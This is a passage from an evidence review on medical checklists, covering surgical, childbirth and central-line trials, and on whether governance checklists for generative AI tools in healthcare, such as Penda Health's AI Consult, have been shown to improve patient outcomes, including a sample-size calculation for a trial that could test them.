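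| Site 8 | 0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Complications fell at every hospital, but they didn't fall most at the hospitals where staff improved most on the six steps. At site 5, no patient got all six, because staff almost never did the airway assessment. But the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Giving antibiotics on time more reliably could explain most of that hospital's improvement.

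The result at Site 1 is harder to explain, since staff there already took nearly all the steps. The checklist also required staff to introduce themselves and briefly discuss what might go wrong. These conversations may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, though the overall result didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room.

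The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have improved care in the same year. Besides introducing the checklist, the researchers also told local leaders where care was falling short, helped to train staff and visited every site. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

### A whole province adopts the list

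*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined surgical checklists under ordinary conditions. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010, and hospitals adopted one quickly. The study compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 procedures in total. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both differences.

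The study was large enough to rule out a benefit close to the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported, but not a smaller one. The plausible range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. A smaller benefit would still matter, because if the fall in deaths was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk, and 61% of them went home the same day. But deaths among emergency patients, who had much more to gain, didn't fall significantly either (from 4.51% to 4.12%). The study was also a before-and-after comparison, and it counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts. Its biggest weakness is that the researchers didn't observe how teams used the checklist.

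### How 98% compliance can hide partial use

From July 2010, the compliance rate reported for Ontario's hospitals as a whole never fell below 98% for the surgical checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation, and the hospital published the percentage. A team that rushed through the items while the surgeon was scrubbing could be counted as completing the checklist, just like a team that stopped and discussed each item.

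Small lapses also add up, as with ARRIVE's 38 components. If lapses are independent, a team that does each of 19 items 95% of the time completes the whole list in 38% of operations. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the list was mandatory and teams fully completed it in 39% of operations.

Staff in a Swiss hospital gave some reasons for poor adherence in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*: colleagues arrived late or talked during the check, nobody knew who was supposed to answer a question, and the team had to cram the list in. According to *Surgical checklists*, theatre staff can recognise the checklist's benefits and still not apply it rigorously. Hospitals that must publish their compliance also have a reason to overstate it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted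 Ontario's figures.

At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced when teams completed it, and 57% higher when they didn't. But a team is most likely to skip the list when a patient is bleeding to death, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference. Selection could also mislead a hospital that uses a checklist for AI drafts. If clinicians do every check only for simple messages or on quiet days, the fully checked replies will look safer even if the checks have no effect.

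### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a better design, called a stepped-wedge trial, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals worked as usual for three months, then started using the checklist one at a time, in random order, three to four weeks apart. Because some specialties were using the checklist while others were still waiting for it, the researchers could separate its effect from a general improvement in care.

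Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The rate was 12.4% when the 820 operations in which the team completed only some or none of it are included. This is the fairer figure because a hospital that adopts a checklist will also have teams that skip it.

Subtraction gives a complication rate of about 15% for the 820 operations, still well below 19.9%. Using part of a checklist may be better than using none, or something other than the checklist may have improved. Orthopaedics also rose from 33% to 55% of operations, but adjusting for specialty, age, health and other factors made little difference. After adjustment, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist, although this estimate also leaves out the 820 operations.

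The trial's main weakness is that it randomised only five specialties. Patients in the same specialty share surgeons and routines, and the analysis didn't account for this, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published ranges. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The trial is still better evidence for the checklist than any before-and-after comparison.

The Norwegian teams completed the whole checklist in 73.4% of operations, according to the nurses in the room. Hospitals in Ontario reported a much higher figure but saw much less benefit. A record of which parts a team completed is more informative than a near-perfect overall completion rate, though these results don't show that lower compliance is better.

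### Better care at birth, but the same outcomes

The BetterBirth trial, reported in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017), tested whether coaching could get staff to use a checklist properly. It matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs. One facility in each pair, chosen at random, received the checklist and eight months of coaching visits, while the other continued as usual.

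After two months of coaching, birth attendants carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% in facilities without the programme. Four months after the coaching ended, the gap had narrowed to 62% versus 44%. But among 157,145 births, the baby died, or the mother died or had a serious complication, in 15.1% of births with the programme and 15.3% without it.

A process measure can therefore rise by 31 points with no visible effect on the outcome measure. Semrau and colleagues don't conclude that the practices are useless, since earlier research supports each of them. The details of the trial point to other explanations:

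- Some steps only find a problem. Attendants measured mothers' blood pressure more often but gave no more magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures when dangerously high blood pressure develops in pregnancy.
- Some of the most important steps remained rare. Proper hand hygiene reached only 35%.
- The coaches brought paper copies of the checklist but no medicines or clinical training. An attendant who lacked a drug or didn't know how to revive a newborn still had the same problem after ticking the box.
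- Use of the list faded. Attendants used it at 56.8% of admissions after two months and 17.4% after twelve. Giving oxytocin soon after birth, which prevents heavy bleeding, fell from 79.5% to 53.9%.

The combined outcome also consisted mostly of illness that women reported themselves, usually by phone, which could have hidden a change in the much rarer deaths. Rates varied so much between facilities that the plausible range ran from 17% fewer bad outcomes to 18% more. The trial therefore can't quite rule out the 15% reduction its designers hoped for, although nothing in the result suggests one.

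*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) pooled the BetterBirth trial with smaller trials from Indonesia and Pakistan. Attendants with the checklist carried out 24 percentage points more of the recommended practices, but mortality didn't differ significantly. In the facilities and months with observers present, the checklist group had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist can save lives where conditions encourage people to use it.

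That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Perinatal deaths, which include stillbirths as well as deaths soon after birth, were lower by only 2.6 per 1,000 in the same facilities and months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 95% of the births with mortality records were in India, so the pooled result also comes largely from BetterBirth data. Another randomised trial is under way in several countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

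Researchers often fail to describe how staff introduced a checklist, so it's hard to learn from the places where it worked. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, a review, found too little detail in surgical studies to judge whether teams followed the checklist more closely when it fitted their daily routine. *Implementation strategies for the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist* (Gama, Semrau and Rosendo, 2025) describes a similar gap in reporting for childbirth.

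### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

The best-known success for checklists is a programme in Michigan's intensive care units, whose results Peter Pronovost and colleagues published in 2006. It aimed to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in a large vein, often to give drugs in intensive care. Bacteria on a line can cause a deadly blood infection. The checklist had five items: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes and clothing, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing the line when the patient no longer needs it.

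Besides using the checklist, the units put all the supplies on one cart so that staff didn't have to search for a drape or go without one. Doctors discussed on daily rounds whether each line could come out. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and staff regularly saw their own unit's infection rate. Infections fell steeply and stayed low. But the study compared units with their own past and had no control group, so it couldn't show how much of the fall came from the programme as a whole or from the checklist in particular.

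England then tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan, which units joined in stages. Infections fell in the units that took part, but also in units that hadn't joined yet. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, count this among the failures to replicate earlier success. "Failure" is a little harsh, since fewer patients got infections. Other campaigns had promoted the same practices, so units may have adopted them before joining the programme.

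The English result does weaken the evidence from Michigan and from Haynes's eight hospitals, though, because those studies relied on before-and-after comparisons. With only that kind of comparison, the English researchers could have credited the programme with the whole fall.

### The conditions for an effective checklist

Catchpole and Russ argue that hospitals borrowed the checklist from aviation without noticing what made it work there. An Airbus A319 carries 13 checklists on a single folded sheet. They average seven tasks, each described in no more than three words, and the crew can check each one immediately. The crew doesn't tick boxes or sign anything. By contrast, a US government checklist for central lines includes the item "empower staff", which nobody can check at a bedside.

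Their other example is the B-17, a bomber whose pilots could easily confuse the flap and landing gear levers. A checklist helped, but engineers also had to redesign the levers.

The medical studies suggest four conditions for a checklist to improve outcomes. Each item should be an act that prevents harm, such as giving antibiotics at site 5. Staff should do it at the point of care, while there is still time to prevent the error. Someone present should be able to stop the process, as nurses could in Michigan. The hospital should also measure what happens to patients, because Ontario's compliance figures couldn't show whether its checklists were helping.

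| Condition | Central-line checklist | Reporting checklist | Governance checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items are acts that prevent harm | Cleaning the skin kills bacteria | Items ask for statements, such as the model's version | A few are, such as restricting access to records, but many ask for a policy |
| Staff do them at the point of care | As the doctor inserts the line | Authors fill it in when they write up the study | Managers use it before purchase and at reviews |
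| Someone can stop the process | A nurse can stop the insertion | An editor can return the paper, but the tool may already be in use | An executive can refuse to buy the tool or switch it off |
| Someone measures patients' outcomes | The unit counts infections | Reviewers usually measure how complete the paper is | Only if the hospital chooses to count harm |

A governance checklist comes closer to meeting the conditions than a reporting checklist, mainly because a hospital can stop using a tool. But the conditions were inferred from a few studies after their results were known, and no trial has tested them separately. Meeting them may not be enough. Catchpole and Russ point out that education, local adaptation, feedback and support from senior staff don't reliably produce good results, and cite a surgical programme in Michigan as an example.

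They also give a more basic reason to doubt the first condition. If a surgical checklist works because it gets the team talking, the individual items may hardly matter. That would fit site 1, where complications fell even though staff took the six steps no more often than before. It fits the Norwegian results less well, because Haugen and colleagues didn't find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, although teams did report handling complex situations better.

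### Where the analogy with AI checklists fails

*A tool to make reporting checklists work* presents the surgical checklist as a precedent for reporting checklists. The precedent helps show how hard it is to get people to follow a checklist, but it doesn't support the idea that a complete research paper protects patients. A surgical checklist changes what happens to the patient during surgery, while a research paper can help only if someone reads it and then chooses or uses a tool differently.

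Doctors knew that antibiotics and clean skin prevented infections before anyone put them on a checklist, but hospitals don't yet know which checks prevent harm from AI drafts. Most physicians in Biro's simulation left errors in the drafts they reviewed, so a governance checklist that gets more physicians to read drafts before sending them may not help patients.

The setting also differs, because a surgical team works in one room, where anyone can speak up when someone skips an item, while a clinician answering portal messages is usually alone. If she had to confirm three items for each of forty drafts a day, she would make 120 confirmations, and nobody would notice if she stopped reading the items.

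Engineers can often build a checklist step into software, which is an advantage over surgery. In the ulcer case, a hospital could add the item "Check older notes for ulcers before recommending ibuprofen" and rely on clinicians to do it every time. If the supplier sent those notes to the model instead, clinicians would have one less thing to remember, much as pilots did after the B-17's levers were redesigned.

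## Has any checklist for generative AI been shown to change outcomes?

No published study appears to show that an ethics checklist, governance framework or certification for generative AI has improved patients' health. Such a study would compare hospitals that use the same AI tools, some with the checklist and some without it. One web search and one search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no such comparison up to December 2026. Two searches could easily miss a study, but recent reviews support the same conclusion.

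*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) screened 10,175 records up to March 2026 and found 19 governance frameworks, only six of which came from primary research. Seventeen scored 3 or less on a seven-point scale for implementability, which covers matters such as resources and likely obstacles. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found so little evidence on whether frameworks improve outcomes that it recommended randomised trials of the frameworks. *From Algorithm to Policy* discusses the subject under the heading "Progress Without Evidence".

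New frameworks still tend to rest on expert opinion. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) was validated by consensus among specialists from several countries. The Joint Commission's certification started only in June 2026, so it has had little time to produce results.

### What local frameworks report

FAIR-AI, the framework that Wells and colleagues built for a large US health system, is one of the more practical examples. It works in five steps:

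1. The leader who wants a tool describes its purpose, expected benefits and worst-case scenarios.
2. A data scientist goes through ten screening questions. A tool that raises no concern on any of them counts as low-risk.
3. Any other tool gets an in-depth review, which usually rates it as moderate or high risk.
4. A committee decides whether to use a high-risk tool, test it in a pilot or study, or reject it.
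5. After launch, the leader regularly attests that staff still use the tool as approved and that it delivers its benefits.

About half of the tools reviewed so far were rated low-risk, which shows that the process can save reviewers time. To find out whether the screening is safe, the health system would have to count harmful errors from the tools it approved as low-risk. Wells and colleagues also found that many tools lacked enough evidence and needed more research or a pilot first. This suggests that the framework affects decisions, but they don't report how many tools it stopped or changed, or any patient outcomes.

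The drafting tool would fail the quick screen because it supports decisions about treatment. One question in the in-depth review is whether the workflow adequately controls the risk. Reviewers might well answer yes because a clinician reads every draft, although most physicians in Biro's simulation left errors in place. The reviewers could follow FAIR-AI exactly and still rely on a safeguard that nobody had tested at their hospital.

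Other local reports have similar gaps. *Mass General Brigham takes ‘clinical trial’ approach to AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system gave an AI scribe to 20 physicians, saw no hallucinations and then expanded it to about 800 clinicians. The absence of hallucinations means little without the number of notes and how they were checked. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, an account of governance at a Chinese hospital, reports more than 24,000 completed patient interactions with a tool that takes symptom histories before appointments, but presents this as a measure of use, not of clinical effectiveness.

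### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

The nearest evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of Penda Health's tool, AI Consult. The tool works a little like an action checklist because it checks clinicians' decisions while they can still change them. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

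An earlier version waited for clinicians to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
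- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still reject the advice.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the records of 5,666 visits.

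| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The error rates in the middle columns follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Even with the tool, about half of visits had a treatment error by the reviewers' standard.

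These results cover the last seven weeks, when Penda actively supported clinicians. In the first month, clinicians received training but little other help, and the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, which chance could explain. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as champions, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers. It also tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. This rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others, for whom the software recorded warnings without showing them.

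The support probably helped, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to it. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. The support wasn't randomly assigned, so the study can't separate these effects.

The main result also warrants caution. The reviewers saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes).

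Patients didn't report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week later, which fewer than four in ten patients answered, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can be a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

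Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. The reports included one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had produced several red warnings. This happened early on, when the software didn't reliably display these warnings.

### The later trial and patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a second trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without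 knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

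The trial found no clear benefit, but it could have missed a useful one. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% reliably, they would have needed about 16,000 patients per group, allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician, but they had fewer than 5,000 per group.

The tool again improved the records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this result in its headline, which is fair as long as readers don't assume that better decisions meant healthier patients.

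Much of the advice also had no effect on care. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewing physicians thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6%. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

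Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. A few such cases among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would hardly change the average. But we can't tell from an anecdote what would have happened without the tool, or how many patients its advice harmed.

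### What the scribe trials measure

Randomised trials of AI scribes have mostly measured effects on clinicians and their notes. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared two commercial scribes with physicians' usual note-writing, and its main measure was time spent on notes. Another US trial introduced a scribe to groups of clinicians in stages to measure its effect on their well-being. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a pilot trial in Japan, in which notes drafted by an LLM and checked by clinicians were of higher quality than notes clinicians wrote alone.

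These are sensible outcomes for a tool meant to save clinicians work. Less exhausted doctors may well make fewer mistakes, but a trial has to measure mistakes to show that. All of the clinicians in the staged US trial worked under a detailed plan for governance, technical work and monitoring, so the trial tested the effect of the scribe but not that of the plan.

### Why a good tool doesn't prove that its checklist worked

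Penda did much of what a governance checklist requires. Before the first study, its staff audited 100 cases from the earlier version of the tool, tried to make the new version fail, and had a system for reporting safety problems. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so it can't show whether these precautions contributed to the fall in errors.

Suppose a trial finds 50 serious errors per 1,000 visits without a tool and 40 with a tool that has passed a checklist. Two very different situations could produce this result:

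| Serious errors per 1,000 visits | No tool | Tool without checklist | Tool with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checklist has no effect | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| The checklist prevents harm | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The trial measures only the first and last columns, which are identical. We would need the middle column to tell whether the checklist was useless or made a dangerous tool safe.

A disappointing result for a tool doesn't show that its checklist failed. The checklist may have removed the tool's worst faults, even if the tool still did no better than ordinary care. A checklist may also do the most good when it leads a hospital to reject a tool, and a trial of tools in use would not measure that benefit.

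### How large a decisive trial would have to be

A decisive trial would give hospitals the same tools and randomly assign half of them to use the checklist. Suppose that 1.0% of patients suffer serious harm without it, and researchers want to detect a fall to 0.8%. They keep the equity test's 5% false-alarm limit and 80% chance of detection, which is called power. If they could assign each patient separately, which is called individual randomisation, the number in each arm (each of the two groups) would be:

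(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.008 × 0.992) ÷ (0.010 − 0.008)² ≈ 35,000

But a governance checklist applies to a whole hospital, so researchers have to assign hospitals rather than patients. Patients at the same hospital share staff, routines and software, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 patients from many different hospitals. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of the outcome's total variation that comes from differences between hospitals.

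A correlation of 0.001 sounds negligible. With an average harm rate of 1%, though, it means that most hospitals' true rates lie somewhere between about 0.4% and 1.6%. That spread is much wider than the 0.2-point fall that the researchers are looking for. They allow for it by multiplying the number of patients by the design effect:

1 + (patients per hospital − 1) × intracluster correlation = 1 + 999 × 0.001 ≈ 2

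The trial now needs about 70,000 patients per arm. At 1,000 patients per hospital, that is 70 hospitals per arm, or 140 in total.

Adding patients at each hospital can reduce the number of hospitals the trial needs, but only to a minimum of 35 per arm. With 10,000 patients per hospital, it would need about 39 per arm. If the correlation were 0.005 instead of 0.001, it would need about 210 per arm at 1,000 patients each. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from existing records before choosing the trial's size.

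The number of patients needed depends even more on the assumed effect. If the checklist leads only half of the hospitals to change anything, the average fall might be 0.1 points instead of 0.2, and the trial would need about 148,000 patients per arm before the adjustment for hospitals. The effect would also be smaller, and the trial larger, if hospitals without the checklist already do most of what it requires. If serious harm is ten times rarer, as it may be for drafted replies to patients, detecting the same proportional fall takes about ten times as many patients.

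To be convincing, the trial would have to be large, and researchers would have to count harm the same way at every hospital. Otherwise, a checklist that encourages staff to report errors could make the hospitals using it look more dangerous. Reviewers shouldn't know which hospitals have the checklist. The researchers should also record which tools each hospital rejected, restricted or changed. If harm fell but these decisions were the same in both arms, the checklist probably didn't cause the drop.

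### Cheaper ways to find out

A certifier could stagger its programme to measure its effect. If 40 hospitals applied at once, the certifier could divide them into four groups that start three months apart, in an order decided by lottery. Hospitals still waiting would serve as a comparison for those that had started, as surgical specialties did in the Norwegian checklist trial. Every hospital would eventually get its certificate, so few would have reason to object.

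The lottery has to set when a hospital begins preparing, not when it receives its certificate, because most changes would happen during preparation. Hospitals that are waiting may start early, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Forty hospitals are too few to detect a small change in rare harm, so this design suits more common outcomes, such as harmful errors in sampled replies.

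Researchers can run a much smaller trial if they plant the errors, because they then control how often errors occur. If clinicians miss 70% of planted errors without a checklist and 50% with it, about 90 errors per arm are enough to detect the difference, or perhaps a few hundred after allowing for differences between clinicians and hospitals. The trial would measure whether the checklist helps clinicians catch the errors, but not how many patients those errors would have harmed or whether clinicians behave differently when errors are rare.

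A third option is to use a process measure already linked to harm. In the first Penda study, reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The left-in-red rate is therefore a plausible early sign of poor treatment. But for tests, the colours had no clear relation to errors, so researchers have to check the link separately for each use.

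Even a good process measure can mislead once people try to improve it. A clinician who wants a green tick could reword the note without changing the treatment. Improving the treatment plan may not be enough either, since better plans in the second Penda trial didn't clearly reduce treatment failure. For the drafting tool, a more direct measure would be the number of replies that recommend ibuprofen to patients with a past ulcer. The danger to these patients is well established, and a clinician can't lower the number by rewording a note.

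### Should authorities require checklists before the evidence exists?

The best reason to use checklists before a large trial has tested them is that hospitals are already using generative AI. A trial in 140 hospitals could take years, and suppliers would replace the models several times before it ended. LSE's *Generative AI in healthcare*, about researcher Robin van Kessel's work, argues for better evidence and regulation before adoption. It would be odd to require a large trial of checklists while letting hospitals adopt the tools without one.

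Some requirements, such as a log and a way to switch off a faulty tool, hardly need a trial to justify them. They cost fairly little, and the log would supply data for later research.

One argument against checklists is that they take staff, expertise and time. Hussein and colleagues found that many smaller organisations lack the staff and expertise that the more comprehensive frameworks require. People whom Wells and colleagues interviewed worried that slow, bureaucratic reviews would hold their health system back. If a tool works, delaying it can harm patients. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year across Penda. By that estimate, a six-month review would allow preventable errors in about 11,000 visits. How much ill health these errors would cause is uncertain, since the later trial found no clear effect on treatment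 failure.

A required checklist can also give false reassurance, and it is hard to remove once hospitals have hired people to run it. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, warns against evaluating tools too much as well as too little, and says governance should focus on patients' outcomes. A long list of documents could easily take up the time staff need to measure those outcomes.

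*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* raises a different objection: much of the Chinese hospital's governance developed as staff ran into problems, so a complete set of rules written beforehand might have covered the wrong ones. The objection has some merit, but the hospital's experience also supports a short checklist. It had to suspend one of its AI services temporarily because nobody had settled who could decide on model updates, a gap that a single question before launch could have exposed.

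Researchers should worry most about the objection that requiring every hospital to use a checklist leaves no comparison group. Wherever an error could seriously harm a patient, an authority could immediately require a log, a named owner and a way to stop the tool. To keep a comparison group for the more expensive items, such as committees, extensive documentation and outside certification, it could set hospitals' starting dates by lottery and publish the error rates of those that have started alongside those of hospitals still waiting.
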